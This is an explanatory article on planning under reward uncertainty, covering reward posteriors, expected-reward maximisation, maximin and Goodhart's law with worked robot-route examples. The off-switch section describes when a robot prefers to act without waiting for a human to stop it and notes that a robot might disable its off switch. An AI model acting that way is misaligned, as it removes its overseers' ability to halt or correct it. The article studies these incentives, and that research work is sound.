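# Risk-averse planning when the true reward function is uncertain

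## Planning when the reward function is uncertain

Risk-averse planning under reward uncertainty concerns how an artificial agent should act when there are several plausible versions of its goal. In automated planning and reinforcement learning, the goal is represented by a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. Standard methods take this function as given. In practice, a designer writes it by hand or trains it from data, which produces a proxy reward that may differ from the one the designer intended.

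Writing down the intended reward is hard even for people who do the task well. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. Both researchers could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently state the right weights. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that people also tend to confuse how good a state is in itself with how useful it is for reaching other good states.

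*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat the reward function it receives as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in the context in which the designer wrote it. This gives the agent a probability distribution over possible reward functions. There are several defensible ways to choose an action given this distribution.

### The decision problem

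The usual model of the agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For a robot on a grid, the states are the cells and the actions are moves north, south, east and west. Moves can fail. In one of Abbeel and Ng's test grids, an action failed 30% of the time and produced a random move.

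A policy maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. "Go east until the wall, then north" is a policy. A policy's return is the expected discounted sum of the rewards from following it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now adds 10 × 0.9² = 8.1 to the return, or half that if the robot has only an even chance of reaching it.

Much of the work on reward uncertainty assumes a linear reward. Features φ₁, φ₂ and so on describe a state in numbers, and each feature has a weight:

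reward(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … = w · φ(s)

In driving, one feature might be 1 if the car has just hit another car and 0 otherwise, and a second might be 1 whenever the car is in the middle lane. The first would have a large negative weight and the second a small positive one. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, argue that assuming the reward is linear in the features need not be very restrictive, since a feature can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the state. But the assumption fails when the features leave out what matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that receives terrain as raw colour values, and probably no set of weights on those values represents the true reward well.

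Linearity brings a large simplification. The weights are constants, so they come out of the expectation, and a policy's return becomes

return = w · μ, where μ = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The vector μ holds the policy's feature counts, the expected discounted total of each feature along its trajectories. Abbeel and Ng call them feature expectations. Without discounting, a robot that crosses two cells of grass and then reaches a target has feature counts of 2 for grass and 1 for the target. With weights of −1 for grass and 10 for the target, its return is 8. If the weight on grass changes to −3, we can calculate the new return of 4 from the same counts, without running the robot again.

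Visitation frequencies apply the same idea to single states and actions. The visitation frequency of a state and action is the discounted sum, over all time steps, of the probability that the agent is in that state and takes that action. With γ = 0.9, a cell that the robot leaves at once and never revisits has a frequency of 1 if it is the starting cell and 0.81 if the robot gets there two steps later; a cell where the robot starts and stays forever has a frequency of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The return is the sum of each frequency times the corresponding reward, whether or not the reward is linear in any interesting features. The frequencies also determine the policy in every state it reaches, because dividing an action's frequency by the total for that state gives the probability that the policy takes that action. A planner can therefore search over frequencies instead of policies, subject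 to linear constraints that keep the frequencies consistent with the transition probabilities.

An agent can also mix policies. If it tosses a coin once at the start to choose which of two policies to follow throughout, its feature counts are the average of the two policies' counts, as Abbeel and Ng note. Some decision rules favour such mixtures over any single policy.

### From evidence to a reward posterior

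Each candidate for the true reward function is a reward hypothesis. An agent begins with a prior, which gives the plausibility of each hypothesis before any evidence. It then applies Bayes' theorem:

posterior probability of r ∝ prior probability of r × probability of the evidence if r is the true reward

The result is the reward posterior. The likelihood requires a model of how the person who supplied the evidence behaves, and that evidence can take several forms.

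With demonstrations, the model assumes an expert who usually takes good actions. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) makes the probability of an action in a given state proportional to exp(βQ*), where Q* is the return, under the hypothesized reward function, from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. A higher β means more confidence in the expert. If two actions have Q* values of 3 and 1 and β is 1, the expert takes the better one about 88% of the time. If β is 0, the expert is equally likely to take either, so the demonstration carries no information.

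Comparisons work similarly. A person picks the better of two trajectories, and the model uses each trajectory's total reward under the hypothesis in place of Q*. This takes much less computation, because the agent only has to sum rewards along trajectories that already exist. With demonstrations, it has to solve a whole planning problem to find Q* for every hypothesis it considers. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) learned features for Atari games, kept them fixed, and then drew 100,000 reward functions from the posterior in about five minutes on a laptop.

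A proxy reward written by a designer is also evidence about the true reward. In the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a designer is more likely to write a given proxy the better the behaviour it produces in the training environment, as scored by the candidate reward function being tested. In their practical approximation, the agent works out how it would behave in training under the proxy, records the feature counts, and then reasons as if an expert had given β demonstrations with exactly those counts. On this view, a proxy reward is evidence about which behaviour is good in the training environment, but not in other environments. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats demonstrations, comparisons and proxy rewards all as choices from a set of options, where the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its reward.

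The posterior over reward functions has an exact formula only in special cases, so researchers usually sample from it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws reward functions in proportion to their posterior probability. The planner then uses a finite set of samples, often a couple of thousand, and weights them equally. Sampling scales badly to large problems. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) instead fits an approximate distribution, which makes it possible to infer a posterior from raw-pixel demonstrations.

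### What the training data leave open

More data shrink some of the uncertainty and leave the rest untouched. Suppose a designer tests a robot on grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava. In every training trajectory the feature count for lava is zero, so the lava weight always appears multiplied by zero:

return in training = w(grass) × μ(grass) + w(dirt) × μ(dirt) + w(lava) × 0

Lava weights of −1,000, 0 and +50 all predict the same behaviour in training, so they have equal likelihood, and two hypotheses that differ only in the lava weight keep the relative probabilities the prior gave them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built their Lavaland experiment on this fact. The lava weight in the designer's proxy, perhaps 0 because nobody thought of lava, doesn't change those probabilities, because it had no effect on anything the designer could have checked.

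Features that always occur together cause a similar gap. If two sensors agree on every patch of ground in training, behaviour there reveals only the sum of their weights, not each weight. The individual weights matter wherever the sensors disagree.

Behaviour can be ambiguous even in places that the expert visits. Ramachandran and Amir describe a small process in which the expert keeps returning to one state, from which its chosen action leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to two others with probability 0.3 each. The expert may value the first state. It may equally be after one of the other two and be using the first as a way to get there. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much of this ambiguity survives with unlimited data. For demonstrations by the imperfect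 expert described above, and for comparisons of complete trajectories, the rewards of transitions that nobody can reach in the training environment remain entirely free. (Some kinds of data also leave the zero point or the unit of the reward function open, which becomes important once a rule compares returns across hypotheses.)

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If the same policy is optimal under every reward function that fits the data, the agent can follow that policy without knowing which reward function is true. Skalse and colleagues use this to test whether a data source is good enough for a given purpose. They also show that a data source that passes in one environment can easily fail in another with different dynamics.

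The prior matters a great deal for weights on which the evidence has no bearing. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for complete ignorance, a prior that peaks at zero for tasks in which most states have negligible reward, and a prior with peaks at both extremes for tasks with a few goal states. These priors would give quite different probabilities of disaster if applied to lava, and no amount of training without lava could correct a bad choice among them.

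### Why a decision rule is needed

A reward posterior describes what the agent has reason to believe about the reward, but it does not by itself rank policies. A policy has one return under each hypothesis, so the posterior gives it a list of returns, each with a probability. If one policy's return is at least as high as every other policy's under every hypothesis, the choice is easy. Usually, though, which policy has the higher return depends on the hypothesis.

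Brown, Niekum and Petrik constructed a small grid in which the best route depends on the uncertain reward. The grid has white and red cells, both of unknown cost, and an exit in the bottom right corner. The single demonstration suggests that the demonstrator has some preference for white over red and wants to reach the exit, but it does not cover the cells at the top right. From there, the shortest way out runs through red. This route is better if red is only slightly worse than white, while a detour is better if red is much worse. The posterior includes both possibilities and does not depend on whether the agent is cautious or bold.

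Regan and Boutilier accordingly state that planning with an incomplete reward needs a criterion for comparing policies, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the best use of the posterior as an open problem. These are the main candidates:

- An agent that maximises expected reward chooses the policy with the highest average return, where each hypothesis counts in proportion to its posterior probability.
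- Under maximin, the agent chooses the policy whose lowest return over the reward hypotheses is highest.
- Minimax regret starts from a policy's regret, its shortfall from the best return possible under the same hypothesis, and selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest.
- A percentile objective, or value at risk, maximises the return that a policy reaches with a chosen posterior probability, such as 90%.
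- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst share of the posterior, such as the worst 5%, and the agent maximises that average.
- Rules that keep the agent close to training-time outcomes subtract the return of a baseline under each hypothesis before comparing hypotheses, or penalise a policy for departing from a trusted reference policy.

### The three-route example

A robot is some distance from a target. It can stay put, take a known path, or take a shortcut over terrain that never appeared in training. Under the reward posterior, the terrain is harmless with probability 0.80, valuable with probability 0.15, and lava with probability 0.05. The returns are as follows.

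| Route | Harmless (0.80) | Valuable (0.15) | Lava (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Known path | 6 | 4 | −1 |
| Shortcut | 9 | 12 | −20 |

The known path avoids the unfamiliar terrain but still has a different return in each column, because each reward hypothesis fixes all the weights at once. One set of weights that produces the table, without discounting, uses features for reaching the target, for each step, and for each cell of unfamiliar terrain. The known path takes six steps, and the shortcut takes three and crosses one unfamiliar cell. Each step has a reward of −1 under every hypothesis. The reward for reaching the target is 12 if the terrain is harmless, 10 if it is valuable and 5 if it is lava, and the reward for crossing the unfamiliar cell is 0, 5 or −22, respectively. Under the lava hypothesis, the known path's return is 5 − 6 = −1 and the shortcut's is 5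 − 3 − 22 = −20.

The training data could easily have been consistent with all three hypotheses. If the target in training was never more than four steps away over familiar ground, the robot would have gone straight to it under each set of weights. In that case, the probabilities in the table come largely from the prior.

The shortcut has the highest return if the terrain is harmless or valuable, and staying put has the highest if it is lava. The known path comes second in every column. Later sections apply each rule to this table. The robot chooses one route without randomising unless stated otherwise.

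## Maximising expected reward

The simplest rule is to average. In the three-route example, the average returns are:

stay put: 0

known path: 0.80 × 6 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × (−1) = 5.35

shortcut: 0.80 × 9 + 0.15 × 12 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.0

So the robot takes the shortcut and accepts a 5% chance of driving into lava. This choice is risk-neutral because it depends only on the average return, not on the spread around it.

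### The posterior mean reward

Let w⁽¹⁾, w⁽²⁾ and so on be the weight vectors of the reward hypotheses, let p₁, p₂ and so on be their posterior probabilities, and let μ be a policy's feature counts. Then

expected return = p₁(w⁽¹⁾ · μ) + p₂(w⁽²⁾ · μ) + …

= (p₁w⁽¹⁾ + p₂w⁽²⁾ + …) · μ

The bracket in the second line is the posterior mean of the weights. It can be separated from μ because the feature counts depend on the policy and the environment, not on which hypothesis is true. Maximising expected return over the posterior is therefore the same as planning with the mean reward function. If the reward is not linear in any features, the same derivation holds with visitation frequencies in place of feature counts.

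In the three-route example, the mean weights are 11.35 for reaching the target, −1 for each step and −0.35 for the unfamiliar cell. The known path takes six steps, so its return is 11.35 − 6 = 5.35. The shortcut takes three steps and crosses the unfamiliar cell, so its return is 11.35 − 3 − 0.35 = 8.0.

Ramachandran and Amir proved a version of this result for policies learned from demonstrations. They wanted the policy with the smallest expected regret (they call regret "policy loss"). The best possible return does not depend on the policy chosen, so the policy with the highest expected return also has the smallest expected regret. The shortcut's expected regret is 1.0 (20 in the lava case, 0 otherwise), compared with 3.65 for the known path. Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for any norm that combines regret across states, but their proof works one state at a time and establishes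 the theorem only for a plain sum or a single starting state.

Maximising expected reward makes planning much simpler in practice, because an agent with 2,000 posterior samples of the reward function can average them and solve one ordinary planning problem. Engineers apply the same rule when they average the scores of several reward models for a language model.

The equivalence holds only if the agent cannot learn more about the reward, as *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains. An agent that can still learn needs the full posterior to work out the value of an observation.

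### Why the average?

The robot makes this trip once, and it will never receive a return of 8.0. The usual justification for averaging anyway comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, which is described in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024). Savage defines an act as a function from states of the world to outcomes. If an agent's preferences among acts meet a few coherence conditions, the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility, calculated from a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique except for its zero point and unit. One condition is that a preference between two acts must not depend on states in which both have the same outcome.

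To apply this to reward uncertainty, we treat the true reward hypothesis as part of the state of the world. Not knowing whether lava is bad is then like not knowing whether it will rain. Agents that break the conditions can run into trouble over time. For example, some of the cautious rules lead an agent to abandon its own plan halfway through.

But Savage's theorem guarantees only that a coherent agent maximises the expectation of some utility function, which need not equal the return, so it does not establish risk neutrality about returns. Suppose the robot counts every negative return five times. The shortcut then scores 9.0 − 5.0 = 4.0 and the known path 5.4 − 0.25 = 5.15, so the robot takes the known path while satisfying all of Savage's conditions. The rule in this section follows from the theorem only if we also assume that the return under the true hypothesis already measures how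 good the outcome is, including any extra aversion to bad outcomes.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz questions an earlier step in the argument, which derives utilities from preferences over arbitrary lotteries between outcomes. He sees no good reason to think that an agent that may care about anything has non-trivial preferences over such lotteries. When the reward function is uncertain, those preferences would have to cover choices between a good result if one reward function is right and a good result if a quite different one is right. A designer may have no settled view on such choices.

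If returns do measure how good outcomes are, a catastrophe already greatly lowers the average. In the example, the shortcut wins with a return of −20 under the lava hypothesis. With everything else fixed, the known path would be better if that return were below −73, or if it stayed at −20 and the probability of lava were above about 17%. Someone who thinks the robot is reckless may believe that losing it is worse than −20, in which case that return should be lowered in the table.

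Stuart Armstrong's *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018) develops this idea into a worked example about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the real goal once it is optimised hard. An agent has a budget of 1,000 to spread over 1,005 variables, with diminishing returns on each. It knows that people care about five of them and about 100 of the other 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100. Some variables are "stiff", meaning that raising them takes 40 times as much of the budget.

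- If the utility function is the average of the five known variables, the agent puts 200 into each and neglects everything else.
- If it is the average of all 105 that people care about, the agent spends something on the cheap unknown variables but almost nothing on the stiff ones.
- If it is the lowest of the 105, which expresses the belief that losing any one of them would ruin the rest, the agent raises the cheap variables together. Once there are about 40 stiff ones, it is almost certain that people care about at least one of them, so the agent protects all 1,005.

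The agent maximises an expectation in all three cases. It is cautious in the last case because of its utility function, not its decision rule. Armstrong admits that the example depends on already having the list of 1,005 variables, and getting that list seems to me the hard part of the real problem.

### Free information and the off switch

An agent that maximises expected reward never does worse, by its own estimate, for looking before it acts when looking is free. I. J. Good proved this in 1967. Torsell traces the idea back through Savage and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, and finds another early version in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. The proof compares two quantities:

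value of acting now = max over routes of Σ P(h) × return

value of looking first = Σ over observations of [max over routes of Σ P(h) × P(observation | h) × return]

Here h runs over the reward hypotheses. The second quantity is at least as large as the first, because a robot that observes before choosing a route can still ignore what it sees and take the route it would have taken without looking. It is strictly larger unless a single route is best whatever the robot observes.

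Suppose the robot has a heat sensor that sounds an alarm 90% of the time if the terrain is lava and 10% of the time if it is not. The alarm has a 14% chance of sounding, and if it does, the probability of lava rises to 32%. The shortcut's expected return then drops to 0, compared with about 3.5 for the known path, so the robot takes the known path. If the sensor stays silent, the robot takes the shortcut. The sensor raises the expected return from 8.0 to about 8.5. A perfect sensor would raise it to 9.0.

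Good's proof assumes that the agent updates by Bayes' theorem on something it has learned for certain. Graves extends the result to uncertain evidence in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*. The proof also assumes that making the observation does not reduce the agent's reward or change the facts that determine whether its actions succeed, so the theorem gives no guarantee to a robot that tests a thin crust by stamping on it. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the unqualified conclusion clearly false and re-examines the proof's assumptions. The guarantee still gives maximising expected reward an advantage over some rivals. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the guarantee does not hold for agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision theories for them.

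A person with an off switch is also a source of information. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, a robot can act at once, switch itself off for a return of 0, or announce its plan and let a person decide whether to stop it. The person knows what the action is worth to her and stops the robot only if it is worth less than 0. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its next best option, is the smaller of two amounts:

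gain = min{ P(good) × average benefit if good, P(bad) × average harm if bad }

This gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks both cases are possible. If the robot announces the shortcut, the gain is 1.0, the smaller of 9.0 and 0.05 × 20. A risk-neutral robot would therefore give up to 1.0 of return for the chance to be stopped. A robot that kept only the mean of its posterior would see no benefit in waiting.

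The result depends on the person's competence. If she makes the wrong decision with probability ε whatever the stakes, waiting is worth 9 − 10ε, and the robot prefers to act at once when ε exceeds 10%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a subtler model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake, and find a similar trade-off. For example, they say a car driving a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. In their simulations, making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants strengthened its incentive to wait, but the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. They also note that the person is the only source of information in the game. If there were other sources, a robot might disable the switch, gather the information itself and then decide.

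### Symmetric priors

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al.) objects in its appendix that planning with the mean reward ignores the uncertainty its method was built to recover. If the robot averages, knowing that it cannot trust the lava weight has no effect on its route.

The problem is worst for terrain that never appeared in training. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the weight of this terrain keeps its prior distribution. Several of the priors that Ramachandran and Amir propose, including the uniform, Gaussian and Laplacian ones, are symmetric about zero, so the unseen terrain has a mean weight of zero and the robot crosses it to save a single step. Widening the prior does not change the route, which is the same whether the two equally likely weights are +22 and −22 or +2,200 and −2,200. The robot would also behave this way if it did no inference and simply optimised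 the proxy in which the designer carelessly left lava at 0.

*All I know is Goodhart* (Armstrong, 2019) shows that the same cancellation occurs for whole reward functions. The true reward is U = V + W, where V is the proxy and W is the unknown error. If every possible W is as likely as −W, the errors average to zero and the agent maximises V as if it were certain that V was the true reward.

His reply is that nobody who worries about Goodhart's law believes in that symmetry. He imagines a factory that makes nails, where the proxy counts straight pieces of metal. The error that turns this proxy into "number of real nails" is plausible. Its mirror image would make the true goal twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of real nails, which nobody wants. If we expect that maximising the proxy would be worse than some default policy, we can write that down:

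W(default) − W(proxy-maximising) > V(proxy-maximising) − V(default) ≥ 0

Conditioning on this inequality removes the symmetry, so the average error is no longer zero and the agent stops maximising the proxy alone. A commenter on the post objected that the restriction penalises only one policy. Unless we know more about the structure of W, the agent can find a different policy that also scores very high on V and avoids the penalty.

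In the three-route example, the shortcut saves three steps, so the robot avoids it once the mean weight of the unfamiliar cell falls below −3. According to the reply, a designer who believes that unfamiliar ground damages robots far more often than it rewards them should have a prior with a mean well below zero, and perhaps below −3. On this view, a symmetric prior misstates what the designer knows, and the error lies in the prior rather than in the averaging rule.

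Some problems remain even with a better prior. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) argues that a mixture of imperfect reward functions is itself an imperfect reward function, which hard optimisation can exploit. Even if the mixture includes the true function, an agent that gives it a probability below one half may sacrifice it completely for the others. For example, the shortcut sacrifices the lava hypothesis, giving the worst return in that hypothesis's column. Armstrong replied that such losses stay limited if the true function drops steeply when something important runs out and the agent's hypotheses include that fact. He agreed that the hypotheses must include the true function.

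*When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) lists the assumptions needed to defend averaging. The hypotheses must include an ideal reward function, share a common scale and build in any diminishing returns. The prior must not penalise the ideal function, for instance for being complicated. The paper describes this penalty as the hardest problem to rule out, because proxies tend to be simpler than what people want.

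Someone who favours a cautious rule must also assume that it guards against errors nobody can write into the posterior. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong argues that if we have a good reason to expect a worst-case rule to work, we can use that reason to improve the probabilities or the reward functions, and then weigh the protection against its drawbacks. He concedes that people may be too clever when they try to write down all their preferences, in which case the cruder rule could be safer in practice. A commenter added a case in which the probabilities themselves are the problem. If an opponent has laid landmines where they will do the most harm, and a driver cannot predict the layout, the driver has to plan for the worst distribution of mines, because the opponent will have tried to choose it.

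## Planning for the worst plausible reward

Under maximin, an agent treats an uncertain reward as the driver treats the opponent's landmines, and chooses the policy whose lowest return is highest. In the three-route example, the lowest returns are:

stay put: 0

known path: −1

shortcut: −20

So the robot stays put. This calculation doesn't use the posterior probabilities, so the robot would make the same choice if lava had a probability of one in a million, as long as lava remained among the hypotheses. The choice between staying put and the known path also depends on a single entry in the table. If the known path returned +0.01 instead of −1 under the lava hypothesis, the robot would take it.

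Regan and Boutilier report that most work on planning with imprecise models uses this criterion. They call a policy's lowest return its security level.

### A game against an adversary

In *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) imagine a robot that must cross a mapped building while an opponent tries to watch it. The robot cannot detect the opponent's sensors, but it knows where they could be and what each one would see. Every possible placement of the sensors assigns a cost to each location, and the negatives of these costs form a reward hypothesis. The robot chooses a policy and the opponent chooses a placement in a zero-sum game.

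Randomising often helps in such a game. Suppose there are two corridors and one camera. If the robot always uses the same corridor, the opponent can put the camera there and see it every time. If the robot chooses by tossing a coin, the opponent sees it half the time, because the opponent may know the odds but doesn't know how the coin landed. McMahan and colleagues solved the game for a map of a hall at Carnegie Mellon University, where the opponent could put a sensor in any of four places, facing any of eight directions. The robot's best strategy was a mixture of several paths, and the opponent's put 99% of the probability on four of the 32 placements.

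A coin toss is harder to justify when the reward function is uncertain, because the true reward function is already fixed and there is usually no opponent to outguess. Randomising can still raise the lowest expected return, but that return is an average over tosses, and a robot that makes one trip gets only one result. In the three-route example, randomising doesn't help, because any chance of leaving the starting point gives a negative expected return under the lava hypothesis.

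The adversary can also represent several requirements that apply at once. In another example from McMahan and colleagues, three judges assess a welding robot, one on speed, one on power consumption and one on precision, and any of them can eliminate it. The entrant should maximise the lowest of the three scores, which is maximin over three known reward functions.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem connects this rule to averaging. Let q be a set of probabilities over the reward hypotheses, chosen by the adversary. If the agent may randomise, then

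max over policies of [min over hypotheses of return] = min over q of [max over policies of expected return under q]

The maximin value is therefore the best expected return under the least favourable probabilities. In the three-route example, staying put has the highest average return once the probability of lava reaches about 85%, if the other two hypotheses keep their relative odds. The maximin robot acts like an averaging robot that assigns lava at least that probability, although the probability given the evidence is 5%.

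However, an agent can't always find a maximin policy by averaging over the worst probabilities. If the camera is equally likely to be in either corridor, both corridors have the same average reward. A robot that averages might then always use the left one, which an opponent could exploit by putting the camera there.

### The linear programme

An agent could have an astronomical number of policies to compare, but visitation frequencies reduce the search to a linear programme. Let x(s,a) be the visitation frequency of action a in state s, and let rᵢ(s,a) be the reward under sample i. Let α(s) be the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′,a′) the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in state s′. The programme is:

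maximise t

subject to

Σ x(s,a) rᵢ(s,a) ≥ t for every sample i

Σₐ x(s,a) = α(s) + γ Σ x(s′,a′) P(s | s′,a′) for every state s

x(s,a) ≥ 0 for every state and action

The first constraint keeps the policy's return at or above t under every sample. Maximising t raises it to the lowest return, so the final t is the maximin value. The second constraint makes the frequencies consistent with the environment by requiring each state's total frequency to equal its starting probability plus the discounted flow into it. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) uses almost the same programme but subtracts an expert's return in the first constraint.

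In the three-route example, the frequencies are just the probabilities of choosing each route, and the first constraint becomes three inequalities:

t ≤ 6x(path) + 9x(shortcut)

t ≤ 4x(path) + 12x(shortcut)

t ≤ −x(path) − 20x(shortcut)

The third inequality keeps t at or below 0, and t reaches 0 only if the robot never takes the path or the shortcut.

Each extra sample adds one constraint. Because returns are linear in the reward, a policy that earns at least t under every sample also earns at least t under any weighted average of the samples. For example, if two samples differ only in their lava weights, −22 in one and 0 in the other, the guarantee holds for every lava weight in between.

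This convenience depends on knowing the transition probabilities. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains that planning with visitation frequencies works for any closed, bounded and convex set of reward functions when the transitions are fixed. If the transitions are uncertain too, the frequencies change with the adversary's choice. The standard methods then assume that the adversary chooses separately in each state, a condition called rectangularity. Even under that assumption, finding the worst-case return of a given policy can be NP-hard when rewards and transitions vary together, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

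Large grids also strain a general-purpose solver. McMahan and colleagues' faster method starts with one policy and one cost function and solves that small game. It then adds the best policy against the opponent's current mixture and the worst cost function for the robot's current mixture, and solves again, until neither side can add anything new. Finding the best policy against a fixed mixture is an ordinary planning problem, so fast standard algorithms can do it. On a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible sensor placements, the method took 18 seconds, compared with 8,713 seconds for solving the full linear programme directly, though the direct solver was also running short of memory. *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward* (2021) takes a related approach to preparing several policies in advance. In each round, its method finds the worst reward for the current set of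 policies and then enlarges the set.

### Learning from an unreliable expert

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, brought this game to learning from demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng had proposed matching the expert's feature counts, which gives nearly the expert's return under any linear reward. But an agent that matches a bad driver's feature counts drives equally badly. Syed and Schapire instead maximise the smallest possible advantage over the expert:

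max over policies of min over w of [w · μ − w · μ(expert)]

The weights w are non-negative and add up to 1. The adversary can therefore do no better than put all the weight on one feature, the one on which the agent compares worst with the expert. The value of this game, v*, is never negative, because the agent could always copy the expert and get 0. With enough demonstrations and computation, the agent's return satisfies

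return ≥ expert's return + v* − ε

for whatever weights are true, where ε is an error that the designer can make small.

To solve the game, the algorithm starts with equal weights and plans for the resulting reward. In each later round, it lowers the weights of features on which the latest policy did well relative to the expert, raises the others, and plans again. After the last round, the agent picks one of the policies at random and follows it throughout. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Syed, Bowling and Schapire later replaced the rounds with the linear programme above, which ran up to 100 times faster and produced a single policy instead of a random mixture.

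Syed and Schapire tested their method on a simulated three-lane highway, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast and ignored other cars. The other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Maximin agent, taught by the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
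| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Maximin agent, taught by the bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Maximin agent without an expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced each expert's figures exactly, whereas the maximin agent improved on them. The guarantee doesn't explain all of that improvement. The fast expert already drives at top speed, so v*, the guaranteed improvement, is zero, yet the agent had fewer than half as many collisions as that expert.

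The agent could improve on the experts because its designers had told it which direction was good for each feature. Non-negative weights mean that more speed never lowers the reward and more collisions never raise it. If the designers don't know whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature forces v* to zero, and the agent goes back to imitating the experts.

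The scale of the features also matters. Without an expert, the adversary puts all the weight on whichever feature has the lowest count. In the driving test, the speed feature was always at least ½, and the two safety features were never more than ½. Any policy that avoids collisions and stays on the road therefore has the same worst case, at any speed. The agent's medium speed probably comes not from maximin itself but from the algorithm, which gives every feature some weight in each round.

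### The case for maximin

The main argument for maximin is that its guarantee doesn't depend on accurate probabilities. A designer only has to say which reward functions are possible. If the true reward function is among them, or is a weighted average of them, the expected return is at least t. This holds even if the prior was too optimistic about lava or the model of the designer's mistakes was wrong, provided those errors did not remove the true function from the set. Syed and Schapire present the worst case as the appropriate target simply because the true weights are unknown.

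Maximin also avoids the problem with symmetric priors, because a possible weight of +22 on unseen terrain can't cancel a possible weight of −22.

The drawback is that the guarantee depends on which reward functions the designer includes. It may not cover the true reward if the set is too small, and it may be worthless if the set is too large. Under a Gaussian prior, for example, no lava weight is impossible, so the return from crossing one cell of lava has no lower bound. The designer therefore has to limit the set, and the obvious way to choose the cut-off is by the probability of the reward functions it excludes.

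Regan and Boutilier object that maximin generally leads to conservative policies. In the three-route example, staying put raises the lowest return by 1 compared with the known path, but gives up an average return of 5.35. Someone who has no idea how likely lava is might accept that trade, but it is much harder to defend for someone with good evidence that the probability is about 5%.

### The planner in Inverse Reward Design

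Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used maximin to turn their reward posterior into behaviour. Their robot draws a set of weight vectors w₁, w₂ and so on from the posterior and plans for the worst of them. They tried two versions. In the whole-trajectory version, the robot adds up the features along a trajectory ξ and then takes the minimum once:

maximise over ξ: minᵢ [wᵢ · φ(ξ)]

In the per-step version, it takes a separate minimum in every state and adds up the results:

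maximise over ξ: Σₜ minᵢ [wᵢ · φ(sₜ)]

The per-step version is more conservative because it lets the adversary change the reward function as the robot moves. Suppose a route crosses one cell of mud and one of gravel. Sample A has a weight of −10 for mud and 0 for gravel, and sample B has the reverse. The route's total is −10 under either sample, so that is the whole-trajectory minimum. The per-step minimum is −20, because it uses sample A on the mud and sample B on the gravel. If a detour has a fixed reward of −15, a whole-trajectory planner crosses both cells and a per-step planner takes the detour, even though crossing is better under both samples.

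The per-step adversary gains its extra power by choosing the reward function according to where the robot is. McMahan and colleagues point out that if an opponent draws a cost function from fixed probabilities, the expected cost is the same whether it draws once at the start or again at every step, so switching alone doesn't hurt the robot.

The per-step version is easier to compute. For each state, minᵢ [wᵢ · φ(s)] is a single number, so the robot can treat these numbers as a new reward function and use any standard planner. The whole-trajectory version is not an ordinary planning problem, because the worst sample depends on the whole route. For that version, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues refer to the linear programme of Syed and colleagues.

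The per-step version also worked better in their tests. They suggest that this was because the robot had only a limited set of samples from an approximate posterior. When the robot takes the minimum at each step, the bad weight for each type of terrain can come from a different sample. When it takes the minimum over a whole trajectory, a single sample has to have bad weights for all the terrain types.

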